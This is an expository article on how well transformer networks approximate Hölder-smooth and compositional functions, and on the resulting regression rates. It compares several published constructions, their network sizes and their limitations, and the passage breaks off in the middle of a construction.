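# How well transformer networks approximate Hölder-smooth and compositional functions, and what this implies for statistical estimation

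## The regression problem, the function classes and the network

A transformer is a neural network for sequences. Its input is a list of vectors called tokens, and its layers alternate between attention, which mixes information across tokens, and a small feedforward network, which acts on each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it is now the basis of large language models and much image and audio processing.

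Approximation theory studies which functions a network can represent, and how closely. An approximation rate describes how fast the required network size grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, uniformly over a class of target functions. Rates matter in statistics because a network fitted to data must be large enough to approximate the target closely but small enough to estimate from a finite sample. This theory is mature for plain feedforward networks, but most results for transformers date from 2022 or later, and their assumptions about the network vary considerably. The value of a theorem depends largely on the size, precision and sparsity of the weights it needs, and on how much its proof relies on attention, since feedforward networks can approximate smooth functions without it.

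The inputs in this theory are real numbers rather than words. An input X consists of T tokens, each with d features between 0 and 1, so X is a point in the unit cube of dimension D = dT.

### Regression and its three errors

The data are m independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ with

$$Y_i = f(X_i) + \xi_i ,$$

where f is the unknown regression function and the noise $\xi_i$ has mean zero and does not depend on $X_i$. The risk of a predictor g is its expected squared error on a fresh pair, $R(g) = E[(g(X)-Y)^2]$. Even f has positive risk, namely the variance of the noise, so the useful quantity is the excess risk $R(g) - R(f)$. Expanding the square gives a cross term between the noise and $g(X)-f(X)$, which averages to zero. What remains is

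$$R(g) - R(f) = E[(g(X)-f(X))^2],$$

the mean squared distance between the predictor and the truth.

Nobody can compute R from a sample. The usual substitute is the average squared error on the m training pairs, $R_m(g)$, and the network in the class with the smallest $R_m$ is the empirical risk minimiser. Let $\hat g$ be the network that training really produces, and let g be any other network in the class that does not depend on the data. Adding and subtracting terms gives an identity:

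$$R(\hat g)-R(f) = [R(g)-R(f)] + [R_m(\hat g)-R_m(g)] + [R(\hat g)-R_m(\hat g)] + [R_m(g)-R(g)].$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is at most ε² if g lies within ε of f everywhere. The second is at most the optimisation error, the gap in training error between $\hat g$ and the true minimiser. The last two make up the estimation error (also "statistical error"), the discrepancy between an average over the sample and an average over the population. The fourth bracket averages to zero because g does not depend on the sample. The third is harder to control because training chose $\hat g$ for its low error on these m pairs, so the standard remedy is to bound the discrepancy for every network in the class at once. This worst-case discrepancy grows as the class gets richer, while the approximation error shrinks. Nearly every rate for a fitted network comes from choosing the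 network size that makes these two quantities equal.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of such arguments, distinguish two versions of the split. The plain version above gives an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a class of fixed size. A lopsided version doubles the approximation and optimisation terms but subtracts a multiple of the excess risk within the estimation term. For squared error with bounded outputs and noise, random fluctuations are small for a predictor close to f, and the subtracted term offsets most of them, leaving an error of order 1/m. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, use the lopsided version to bound the expected excess risk by the estimation error plus 2ε² plus twice the optimisation error.

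Most of the theory assumes that the optimisation error is zero, which is a strong assumption. In *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, Takakura and Suzuki (2023) acknowledge that finding the empirical risk minimiser is difficult in practice because the objective is not convex, but they do not analyse the problem further. He et al. include the optimisation error in their final bound as an unspecified number. Proving that training converges to a stationary point would not show that this error is small, since a stationary point can have a training error far above the minimum.

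Excess risk averages over the distribution of X, so a bound on the approximation error that holds at every point of the cube carries over to any distribution. A bound on the average error over the cube is enough if X has a bounded density, but otherwise the data may concentrate in a small region where the network is badly wrong. Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets*, prove both kinds of bound, but use a larger network for the pointwise one.

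### Smooth functions and compositional functions

No rate is possible without some restriction on f. The classical restriction is Hölder smoothness, with an exponent β > 0. For β up to 1, a function belongs to the Hölder class if it is bounded and

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,\|x-y\|^{\beta}$$

for all x and y, with one constant C for the whole class. The square root on [0,1] is an example with β = 1/2: the difference $|\sqrt x-\sqrt y|$ never exceeds $\sqrt{|x-y|}$, although the slope at zero is infinite. At β = 1 the condition says that the function has a bounded slope (Lipschitz continuity).

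For β above 1, let β = s + λ, with s a whole number and 0 < λ ≤ 1. All derivatives up to order s must exist and be bounded by C, and those of order s must satisfy the inequality above with exponent λ. For example, $x^{3/2}$ on [0,1] has β = 3/2. Its first derivative, $\tfrac32\sqrt x$, is Hölder with exponent 1/2, and its second derivative is unbounded near zero. Under this convention, a whole number β = k requires only k − 1 derivatives, the last of them Lipschitz. Jiao, Wu and colleagues point out that the k-th derivative need not exist everywhere.

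The distinction between the two ranges of β affects how a network should approximate f. When β is at most 1, f is nearly constant on a small cell, so a construction can store one number per cell. When β is larger, f is close to a polynomial on the cell, and a network that stores only constants does not use the extra smoothness. Many of the transformer results cover only β at most 1, including those in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) and those of He and colleagues. Lai and Sun treat every β.

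A compositional function satisfies a different kind of restriction: it is a chain of simple steps, each with few inputs. Picture a tree with eight inputs, $x_1$ to $x_8$, along the bottom. In the row above, four functions each take two neighbouring inputs and return one number. Two functions in the next row each take two of those numbers. At the top a single function takes the last two and returns f(x). In symbols,

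$$f(x) = g_7\big(g_5(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)),\; g_6(g_3(x_5,x_6),\,g_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

The function f depends on all eight inputs, but each step depends on at most two. If each step is smooth, a network can approximate the steps one at a time, and the rates then depend on the smoothness and number of inputs of the individual steps.

### The best possible rate

How well can any method do on a Hölder class, with no restriction to neural networks? Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, settled the question under regularity conditions. In root-mean-square distance the best achievable error over functions of D variables with smoothness β shrinks like $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. Squaring gives the minimax rate for excess risk,

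$$m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)} .$$

If one demands accuracy at every point instead of on average, the rate is the same except that m/log m replaces m.

We can work out the exponent by hand. We divide the cube into about $h^{-D}$ cells of side h, and in each cell we place either nothing or a smooth bump of height about $h^{\beta}$, the tallest that the smoothness condition allows. Every pattern of bumps is a valid f, and an estimator that gets a fixed fraction of the cells wrong has a squared error of about $h^{2\beta}$. Each cell contains about $mh^D$ samples, and telling a bump from nothing through noise of constant size takes about $h^{-2\beta}$ samples. If $mh^D$ is smaller than $h^{-2\beta}$, an estimator cannot reliably tell which cells contain bumps. The two quantities are equal at $h = m^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$, and the resulting error $h^{2\beta}$ is the minimax rate. Jiao, Wu and colleagues give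 the rigorous version for Gaussian noise and inputs whose density stays between two positive constants. The bound applies to every estimator, so a transformer can at best match this rate uniformly over the class.

The rate is poor when D is large. Cutting the excess risk tenfold takes $10^{\,1+D/(2\beta)}$ times as much data. For β = 1, this factor is $10^2$ at D = 2 and $10^5$ at D = 8. Eight coordinates is a tiny input for a transformer, such as four tokens with two features each. With ten tokens of ten features each, D is 100 and the factor is $10^{51}$, which is unattainable in practice. This is the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness offsets it, since the factor depends only on the ratio D/β. At D = 8, a function with β = 4 has a factor of only $10^2$. But when inputs have thousands of coordinates, it seems unlikely that the target's smoothness would grow in proportion to D.

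Because the rate is optimal, no better algorithm can improve it. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) concludes, as is usual, that a faster rate requires a further assumption on the structure of f, and lists older examples such as additive models, which are sums of functions of one variable. The compositional class is the broadest such assumption in common use. If the two-input steps in the tree above gave the same rate as D = 2, a tenfold improvement would require $10^2$ times as many samples instead of $10^5$ times as many.

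### The transformer in the proofs

The network receives X as a matrix with d rows and T columns, one column per token. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector of length w and adds a positional encoding P, a fixed or trainable matrix with one column per position:

$$Z = EX + P .$$

The network needs the encoding P to represent targets that depend on the order of the input tokens. Attention and the feedforward layer treat all positions alike, so without P, swapping two input tokens would only swap the corresponding outputs.

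Next comes self-attention with H heads. For one head, three matrices produce a query $W_Q z_j$, a key $W_K z_j$ and a value $W_V z_j$ from each token $z_j$. The score of token i for token j is the inner product of key i with query j. The softmax function turns the scores for token j into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((W_K z_i)^\top (W_Q z_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp\big((W_K z_k)^\top (W_Q z_j)\big)} .$$

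The head averages the values with these weights, a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to length w, and the layer adds the results of all heads to its input:

$$z_j \;\longmapsto\; z_j + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{ij}\, W_V z_i .$$

The separate $z_j$ term on the right is the residual connection. If two tokens have scores 0 and log 3, their weights are 1/4 and 3/4. Multiplying both scores by ten gives the second token all but about one part in 59,000 of the weight. In the limit of very large scores this becomes hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. Hard attention is much easier to reason about, and several early proofs used it and then approximated it by softmax with very large parameters. He and colleagues object that this makes the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input, grow uncontrollably,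 which worsens the estimation error.

The feedforward layer then acts on every token separately, with the same weights for each:

$$z_j \;\longmapsto\; z_j + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z_j + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t,0).$$

The network is a sequence of K blocks, each with one attention layer and one feedforward layer. The feedforward layer acts on each token separately, so tokens exchange information only in the attention layers. A readout then reduces the output matrix to the single number that regression requires. Lai and Sun take one fixed entry and clip it to a bounded range, while Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, take a linear combination of all entries.

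These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which practical transformers include. They also omit the usual division of the scores by the square root of the head size, but that is harmless because the weights can absorb it. The published proofs depart further from practice, and from one another, mainly over the residual connections:

| Work | Residual around attention | Residual around feedforward | Feedforward part of a block |
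|---|---|---|---|
| Takakura and Suzuki | yes | no | several layers |
| Jiao, Lai and colleagues | yes | yes, in the definition | one hidden layer |
| Lai and Sun | yes | no | several layers |
| He and colleagues | yes | yes | one hidden layer |
| Shi and Liao | no | no | one hidden layer |

All five use softmax, though Takakura and Suzuki let each token attend only to a window of neighbours. The word "standard" in a title does not always refer to the same architecture. Lai and Sun use it for a network without the second residual connection and with feedforward parts whose depth can grow as ε shrinks. He and colleagues reserve it for networks with every residual connection in place, and they list the work of Jiao, Lai and colleagues among those that drop some, even though that paper's formula for the feedforward layer includes one. Takakura and Suzuki remark that a slight modification extends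 their argument to the original architecture, which suggests that their proof omits a residual connection more for convenience than out of necessity.

Shi and Liao also handle the input differently, putting the whole vector of D coordinates into the first token and appending many blank tokens that carry only positional encodings. The number of tokens then grows with the desired accuracy and does not depend on the length of the data.

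### Size and capacity

"Size" can mean several things, and a theorem that is frugal in one can be extravagant in another. Depth is the number of blocks K, together with the layers inside each feedforward part when there are several. Width covers the embedding length w and the number W of hidden units in the feedforward layer. Attention adds the number of heads H and the head size S, the length of the query and key vectors. From these Jiao, Lai and colleagues obtain the total number of parameters. For a network with one output per token it is

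$$N = wd + wT + w + K\,(4HSw + 2Ww + W + w).$$

For an input of eight tokens with four features each, a network with w = 16, two heads of size 8, W = 64 and two blocks has 208 parameters in the embedding, positional encoding and readout, 2,048 in the attention layers and 4,256 in the feedforward layers, for a total of 6,512. As ε shrinks, He and colleagues keep the width fixed and increase the number of blocks, while Jiao, Lai and colleagues keep the number of blocks fixed and increase W.

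Some theorems count only the nonzero weights. A matrix between two layers of a thousand units each has a million entries, but a construction may use only a few thousand of them, so Takakura and Suzuki define their class with a cap on the number of nonzero entries. Such a sparse class is much smaller than the set of all networks with the same width and depth, but ordinary training does not enforce the cap.

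The magnitude of the largest weight and the number of bits per weight are easy to overlook. A single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information in its digits, so a network with few parameters may still encode a huge lookup table. With b bits per weight, N weights can produce at most $2^{Nb}$ different functions, so N alone does not bound the number of functions.

Bounding the estimation error requires a more direct measure of how rich a class is, the covering number. The covering number of a class at radius r is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain the class. For example, if the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values at any point, the constant functions on [0,1] with values between 0 and 1 have covering number 5 at radius 0.1. Balls around the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 contain the whole class, and four balls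 would not be enough.

Metric entropy is the logarithm of the covering number. Cut the interval into N pieces and allow a separate constant on each. The covering number at radius 0.1 is now $5^N$, while the metric entropy is N log 5, or about 1.6N. Entropy thus grows in proportion to the number of free parameters, and the estimation error is roughly entropy divided by m, or the square root of that ratio in the cruder analysis. For networks with N weights, none larger than B, Jiao, Wu and colleagues give the bound

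$$\text{metric entropy at radius } r \;\le\; N\log\!\Big(\frac{2B\Lambda}{r}+1\Big),$$

where Λ is the most that the network's output can change per unit change in its weights. Large weights look cheap here because they sit inside a logarithm. The catch is Λ, which in a deep network can be as large as a power of B with the depth as exponent, and for softmax attention with huge scores it may be worse still.

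VC dimension measures the richness of a class without using a distance. It is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. For real-valued networks, the rule is whether the output is positive. The rules "x is greater than a", one for each threshold a, have VC dimension 1, because a single point can receive either label but no threshold gives "yes" to the left of two points and "no" to the right. The VC dimension equals the number of parameters here, but this is a coincidence. The rules "sin(ax) is positive" also have one parameter, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because for suitably spaced points some a produces any given labelling. As the number of points grows, a must be larger and specified to more digits. A parameter count therefore bounds the VC dimension only under a further condition, such as a limit on the number of arithmetic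 operations the network performs.

A universal approximation theorem states that for each continuous function and each ε, some sufficiently large transformer approximates the function to within ε. But continuous functions can oscillate arbitrarily fast, so no single network size works for all of them. Without a fixed size, there is no bound on the entropy of the network class, and we need that bound to balance entropy against ε² when choosing a network for m samples.

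## Approximating Hölder functions with a grid and a lookup table

The oldest way to prove an approximation result for transformers is to turn the network into a table of stored values. Cut the unit cube into cells of side h, store the value of f at the centre of each cell, and return that value for every input in the cell. No point of a cell is farther than $\sqrt D\,h/2$ from its centre, so for β at most 1 the error is at most $C(\sqrt D\,h/2)^\beta$. An error of order ε therefore requires h of order $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$, and the number of cells is of order

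$$h^{-D} = \varepsilon^{-D/\beta}.$$

For β = 1, C = 1 and D = 4, the error bound is h. An error of 0.1 takes $10^4$ = 10,000 cells, and an error of 0.05 takes $20^4$ = 160,000. Halving the error multiplies the size of the table by $2^{D/\beta}$, which is 16 here and would be 256 for β = 1/2.

A transformer can easily store the table in its feedforward layers, but reading it is harder because those layers act on one token at a time and the correct cell depends on all T tokens. Attention must first put enough information into each token to identify the whole sequence.

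### Giving each token a code for its sequence

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, gave the first universal approximation theorem for transformers. In their example, the word "I" enters the network as the same vector in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", but the target function may require different outputs for it. They solve this with a contextual mapping, which assigns a number to every token of every sequence in a finite set. The T numbers within a sequence all differ, and no number occurs in two different sequences. A feedforward layer can then look up the correct output from a token's number alone.

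A plain average of the tokens does not give such a mapping. Replacing "happy" with "Bob" changes the average, but changes to several tokens at once can cancel. For example, the sequences (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.5) have the same average.

The proof by Yun and colleagues first replaces the continuous target with a function that is constant on each cell of a grid. It then represents this function with a modified transformer that has hard attention and specially designed activation functions. Finally, it approximates the modified network with an ordinary one that uses softmax and ReLU. Each block has two heads of size one, four hidden units and both residual connections. Only the depth grows, and the contextual mapping alone takes $h^{-d}+1$ attention layers. For $h = 0.1$, this is 101 layers with two features per token ($d = 2$) and 10,001 with four ($d = 4$). The theorem covers every continuous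 target on a bounded domain, provided the network has a trainable positional encoding, but it gives no rate for a smoothness class.

Transformers used in practice are far shallower than this. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, attribute this depth to the habit of treating softmax as an approximation of hard attention. They prove that a single layer of hard attention cannot be a contextual mapping, however many heads it has.

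Hard attention can produce the same output for different sequences. Suppose each token has one feature, and the two sequences are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8. When a head computes its output for the token 0.1, the score of every token is a fixed multiple of that token's value. If the multiple is positive, hard attention selects the largest token, and if it is negative, the smallest. If it is zero, all four tokens tie and the head averages them. The two sequences have the same largest token, smallest token and average, so the outputs at the token 0.1 are identical for both, however many heads are used. Softmax attention can distinguish the sequences because it also gives the middle tokens some weight. With a multiple of 1, the weighted average of the tokens is 0.521 for the first sequence and 0.512 for the second.

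Kajitsuka and Sato show that a single softmax head is enough in general, even when its query, key and value matrices all have rank one. The theorem applies to any finite set of sequences in which no sequence repeats a token and distinct tokens are at least a fixed distance apart. Its proof rests on the Boltzmann operator, which averages a list of scores using the softmax weights of the same scores:

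$$\mathrm{boltz}(a) = \frac{\sum_i a_i e^{a_i}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}} .$$

The rank-one matrices project every token onto one direction, chosen so that distinct tokens land at distinct points. Scaling up the queries and keys then separates unequal scores by at least 2 log T + 3. At that spacing, two lists that do not contain the same scores have different Boltzmann values, so the head returns different outputs for the same token in different sequences. Two different tokens remain distinct after the residual connection adds the head's output, because the construction limits that output to a quarter of the smallest distance between tokens.

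The resulting codes are distinct but can be exponentially close together, so separating them can require very precise weights. Kajitsuka and Sato place one such head between two feedforward networks and again obtain universal approximation, this time with a single attention layer.

### A network of fixed depth

Jiao, Lai and colleagues turned this construction into a rate. Their target maps a sequence to a sequence, and each entry of the output is a Hölder function of the whole input with β at most 1. For average error they need only two blocks, with embedding length w = d, one head of size one and

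$$W = 5T\,\lceil \varepsilon^{-D/\beta}\rceil$$

hidden units. The error is at most $4D^2C\varepsilon$. Only W depends on ε, so the number of parameters N is of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$, the same as the number of cells.

The positional encoding adds 0 to every entry of the first token, 2 to the second, 4 to the third, and so on. Tokens in different positions then have entries in separate intervals, so they are never equal, which satisfies the condition on repeated tokens. The set of tokens also determines their order.

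The first block sets $W_O$ to zero, so its attention layer passes the input through unchanged. Its feedforward layer rounds every coordinate to the grid. An exact staircase is impossible because ReLU networks are continuous, so each jump becomes a steep ramp:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z/\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z/\delta-1)$$

climbs from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to δ. Rounding is cheap because the layer treats each coordinate separately. It takes at most $2D(1/h+1)$ hidden units, which is 88 for D = 4 and h = 0.1.

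The second block's attention layer is Kajitsuka and Sato's single head. After rounding, only $h^{-D}$ different sequences remain, so the head produces at most $T h^{-D}$ codes.

The last feedforward layer is the table. It projects the codes onto a line where they land at distinct points $s_i$, and builds a narrow spike around each:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(R(s-s_i)-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(R(s-s_i))+\mathrm{ReLU}(R(s-s_i)+1).$$

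The spike equals 1 at $s_i$ and falls to 0 at distance 1/R. For large enough R, the spikes do not overlap, and the layer returns the stored output for whichever code it receives. Each code requires three hidden units. With D = 4, two tokens and h = 0.1, the spikes need 60,000 units, so the lookup table makes up almost the whole network.

The residual connection in this layer adds the code itself to the stored output, where it is unwanted. Jiao, Lai and colleagues keep the connection but cancel its effect with another 2w hidden units, which subtract the input using the identity $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Because the connection then contributes nothing, He and colleagues have some grounds for listing the paper among those that drop it. They also say that Kajitsuka and Sato drop the connection, although Kajitsuka and Sato include it in their definition and He and colleagues elsewhere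 list their work among the results for the full standard architecture.

Every output position has its own codes, so each output can depend on the entire input. Jiao, Lai and colleagues count this as an advantage over recurrent networks, whose output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. However, the advantage comes from unmasked attention, and transformers that generate text have the same restriction as recurrent networks because they mask later tokens.

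### From average error to worst-case error

The network rounds an input incorrectly when one of the input's coordinates falls on a ramp. Such inputs occupy a volume of at most Dδ/h, so a small enough δ makes their effect on the average error negligible. But some remain for every positive δ, and at the worst of them the error may be as large as the target function. The theorems of Yun and colleagues and of Kajitsuka and Sato bound only an average error. Jiao, Lai and colleagues bound the worst-case error with a shifting trick from the theory of feedforward networks.

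Suppose D = 1 and a network g is within ε of f except on the ramps. We evaluate g at x − δ, x and x + δ, and take the middle value. If δ is at most h/3, at most one of the three points lies on a ramp. At least two of the values are then within $\varepsilon + C\delta^\beta$ of f(x), because f changes by at most $C\delta^\beta$ over a distance δ. The middle value always lies between these two, wherever the third falls, so it satisfies the same bound. For example, if the values are 0.48, 0.50 and 7.3, the result is 0.50.

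With $D$ coordinates, the construction repeats the step one coordinate at a time. This requires $3^D$ shifted copies of the network and adds at most $DC\delta^\beta$ to the error. The copies are easy to make because changing the positional encoding shifts the input. A small ReLU network finds the middle of three values in two layers, so the full construction has $2 + 2D$ blocks.

The exponent of ε stays the same, but the constant grows exponentially with D. The embedding length, the number of heads and the number of hidden units each grow by a factor of $3^D$. The parameter count contains the product of w and W, so it grows by a factor of roughly $9^D$. Most of these weights are zero because the copies run side by side without interacting, but a count of all available weights includes the zeros.

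### A network of fixed width

He and colleagues build the same table in a tall, narrow network. For β at most 1 they prove that a transformer of fixed width, with all residual connections in place, approximates every function in the Hölder class to average error ε using

$$K = O(\varepsilon^{-D/\beta})$$

blocks. Here the feedforward residual connections do useful work, since each layer changes a few values and passes the rest on unchanged.

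Rounding takes D/h layers, each of which handles one interval for one feature at one position. If the value lies in that interval, the ReLU term equals minus the value's distance from the left end, so adding the term to the input moves the value to the grid point at that end. Values outside the interval don't change. One softmax head then assigns the codes, as in Kajitsuka and Sato.

The lookup uses two layers for each code. The first adds a large constant to every entry of a token that is close to the corresponding entry of the code, so only a matching token receives the constant in all d entries. The second detects the match by summing the entries, then replaces the token with the stored output plus an offset. The offset keeps later layers from altering the result, and a final layer subtracts it. The network has $D/h + 2Th^{-D} + 2$ blocks in total, and attention is active in only one.

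The following table compares the constructions for D = 4 (two tokens with two features each) and ten cells per side. The parameter counts include every available weight.

| Construction | Blocks K | Embedding length w | Hidden units W | Heads H | Parameters N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, average error | 2 | 2 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 million |
| Fixed depth, worst-case error | 10 | 810 | 8,100,000 | 81 | 131 billion |
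| Fixed width, average error | 40,042 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 million |

The theorems guarantee only that these sizes are sufficient, so a better construction might need far fewer parameters. Still, a worst-case guarantee that requires 131 billion parameters for a function of four variables has no direct practical use.

The proof by He and colleagues contains a repairable error. They leave gaps between the cells for the ramps and compute the total volume of the gaps as $(1-p)^D$, where p is the fraction of each axis that the cells cover. This is the volume of the points with every coordinate in a gap. But the rounding fails if even one coordinate is in a gap, and the volume of the points where this happens is $1-p^D$. For D = 4 and p = 0.9, the two volumes are 0.0001 and 0.34. Narrower gaps fix the argument but require steeper ramps. The number of blocks depends on the number of cells, so the rate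 does not change. The repair also makes the theorem's extra assumption that D > 2β unnecessary, since that assumption served only to keep the gap width positive in the original calculation.

Depth and width are interchangeable to a large extent. The lookup layers for different codes do not interfere, so a network can run them side by side on copies of the input instead of one after another. He and colleagues show that any combination with

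$$K\,W = O(\varepsilon^{-D/\beta})$$

is possible, from six blocks upwards. This product does not fix the total number of parameters. Running n layers in parallel in their construction also makes the embedding n times as long, so a full weight matrix has n² times as many entries, of which only a fraction 1/n can be nonzero. Jiao, Lai and colleagues avoid this at fixed depth, at least for average error, because their embedding length stays at d.

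### Why smoothness above 1 does not help

Both theorems stop at β = 1 because the table approximates the function by a constant on each grid cell. For f(x) = x on [0,1], the best constant on an interval of length h is the midpoint value, which is off by h/2 at the ends. Reaching an error of 0.05 therefore takes ten intervals, even though f has derivatives of every order.

Nor is this peculiar to straight lines. Jiao, Lai and colleagues give a short argument that covers every function. Take two points x and y and a partition that puts them in one cell, whose diameter is at most twice their distance. A constant on that cell has the same value at both points, so

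$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le 2 \times \text{the approximation error}.$$

If the error shrank faster than the cell diameter for every partition, |f(x) − f(y)| would shrink faster than the distance between x and y. The derivative of f would then be zero everywhere, so f would be constant. A single fixed family of uniform grids needs a more careful argument, but there too the error of a piecewise constant approximation cannot in general improve on order h.

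The loss is large for smooth targets. Up to constant factors, if β = 2, D = 4 and ε = 0.1, a rate of $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ would mean a network size of 100, but a table of constants still needs 10,000 cells. He and colleagues attribute this loss to the difficulty of building piecewise polynomials from token-wise feedforward layers.

### A proof in which attention only averages

Jiao, Lai and colleagues also give a second proof, which replaces the contextual mapping of Kajitsuka and Sato with something much simpler. It uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which expresses a function of many variables through sums and functions of one variable:

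$$f(x_1,\dots,x_D) = g\Big(3\sum_{p=1}^{D} 3^{-p}\,\phi(x_p)\Big).$$

The function φ takes the binary digits of a coordinate, doubles them, and writes them in base 3 with D − 1 empty places after each. The powers of 3 then shift each coordinate's digits into places that the other coordinates leave empty. For D = 2, take $x_1 = 3/4$, or 0.11 in binary, and $x_2 = 1/4$, or 0.01. Interleaving their digits gives 1, 0, 1, 1, and the sum is 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 + 2/81 = 62/81. No two coordinates share a place, so 62/81 identifies both inputs.

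Feedforward layers compute an approximate contribution for each token from its own coordinates. One attention layer then sums these contributions. Its query and key matrices are zero, so every score is zero, every weight is 1/T, and the head returns the average. The output matrix multiplies this average by T to give the sum. A final feedforward layer looks up the value of g.

This construction is another form of the grid and lookup table. Keeping q binary digits of each coordinate cuts each axis into $2^q$ intervals, so the last layer must store $2^{qD}$ values, or 65,536 for q = 4 and D = 4. With q of order (1/β) log₂(1/ε), the hidden width is again of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$, while the depth grows like log(1/ε) because extracting more digits takes more layers. The function g is also very rough, with a Hölder exponent of only about 0.16 for β = 1 and D = 4, so collapsing four variables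 into one does not make the problem easier.

The theorem bounds only the average error and relies on a modified feedforward layer with a separate bias for each position, but it allows any mixing layer that can average the columns, including hard attention with ties. It is consistent with the earlier negative results because the feedforward layers here encode each token before attention acts. Those results concern averages of raw tokens, which can coincide, and a single layer of hard attention on its own, which cannot separate all sequences.

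In every one of these fixed-depth and fixed-width constructions, a single attention layer passes information between tokens, and in the second proof its weights do not depend on the input. Some exchange of information between tokens is necessary, but for this class of functions a simple sum is enough. The second proof therefore suggests a more modest reading of the results than the plain-language summary by Jiao, Lai and colleagues, which presents them as helping to explain why attention is powerful. The parameter count also has the same exponent as the best upper bounds that Jiao, Lai and colleagues cite for fixed-depth feedforward and recurrent networks with D inputs, so the theorem shows no advantage in the rate.

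Experiments give some support to the idea that simpler mixing can replace some of the attention in a transformer. Yun and colleagues swapped some attention layers in trained transformers for simpler operations, such as separable convolutions, and found that certain mixed models performed better than the pure transformer. Those models kept some attention layers, so the experiments do not show that averaging alone would be enough in practice.

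## Approximating with local polynomials and with softmax averages

Smoothness above β = 1 does not improve the approximation rate of a lookup table with one number per cell. Lai and Sun remove this limit by giving each cell a polynomial. Shi and Liao keep one number per cell but use softmax attention to average the stored values, with weights that decrease with distance from the input. Both papers use their approximation theorems to derive regression rates that are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

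### A polynomial in every cell

Let $\bar x$ be the lowest corner of the cell that contains x, and write β = s + λ as before. The Taylor polynomial of degree s at $\bar x$ is

$$p(x)=\sum_{|\alpha|\le s} c_\alpha\,(x-\bar x)^{\alpha}.$$

Each α is a list of D exponents that sum to |α|, and $(x-\bar x)^\alpha$ is the product of the coordinates of $x-\bar x$ raised to those exponents. The coefficients $c_\alpha$ come from the derivatives of f at $\bar x$. Within a cell of side h, p differs from f by at most a constant times $h^\beta$. Reaching an error of ε therefore requires about $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ cells for every β.

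For example, f(x) = x² on [0,1] has β = 2, so the polynomials are straight lines. With ten cells, the network stores the value 0.09 and the slope 0.6 for the cell that starts at 0.3. At x = 0.37 the line gives 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.132, and the true value is 0.1369. The largest error over the interval is 0.01, while a table of ten midpoint values is off by almost 0.1 at x = 1.

The saving grows with the number of inputs. For D = 4 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, β = 1 requires 100 cells per side, or $10^8$ in total, while β = 2 requires only ten per side, or $10^4$ in total. With β = 2, each cell stores five numbers, a value and four slopes, so the table shrinks from 100 million numbers to 50,000.

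A polynomial may multiply coordinates that belong to different tokens, which token-wise feedforward layers cannot do on their own. Lai and Sun solve this with an attention head that weights all tokens equally and copies all D coordinates into every token. The feedforward layers can then work like an ordinary network with D inputs.

Their network carries out the following steps:

1. A feedforward part rounds x to the corner $\bar x$ with the usual staircase of ramps, and also keeps the remainder $x-\bar x$.
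2. Attention layers and one wide feedforward layer turn $\bar x$ into the coefficients $c_\alpha$.
3. In parallel, other feedforward layers compute the monomials $(x-\bar x)^\alpha$.
4. The last feedforward part multiplies each coefficient by its monomial and adds up the products.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they cannot multiply exactly. Lai and Sun approximate multiplication with a method that Yarotsky developed for feedforward networks. Since $xy = \tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$, it is enough to approximate squares. The approximation of x² on [0,1] starts from the line x, which is off by at most 1/4, and subtracts finer and finer zigzags. Each zigzag takes a fixed number of extra layers and cuts the largest error by a factor of four, so nine zigzags bring it below one in a million. Reaching error ε takes depth of order log(1/ε), which is why the theorem needs feedforward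 parts with many layers. A tree of pairwise multiplications then gives the higher monomials.

### How attention identifies the cell

The codes from Kajitsuka and Sato's single softmax head can get exponentially close together as the number of distinct tokens grows, and here that number is a power of 1/ε. To keep the weights growing only polynomially in 1/ε, Lai and Sun build the code more gradually, using T attention layers.

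A feedforward layer projects each token to a number, so that different tokens get numbers at least 2 apart. Suppose a sequence of three tokens becomes 4, 9, 6. The first attention layer finds the largest number, 9. The next feedforward layer adds $w_1\cdot 9$ to a running total and sets the 9 to zero. The second round finds 6 and adds $w_2\cdot 6$, and the third finds 4 and adds $w_3\cdot 4$. With suitable weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$, the total identifies the set of tokens, which also determines their order because each token already includes its positional encoding. Adding a token's own number to a large multiple of the total gives every token its own code.

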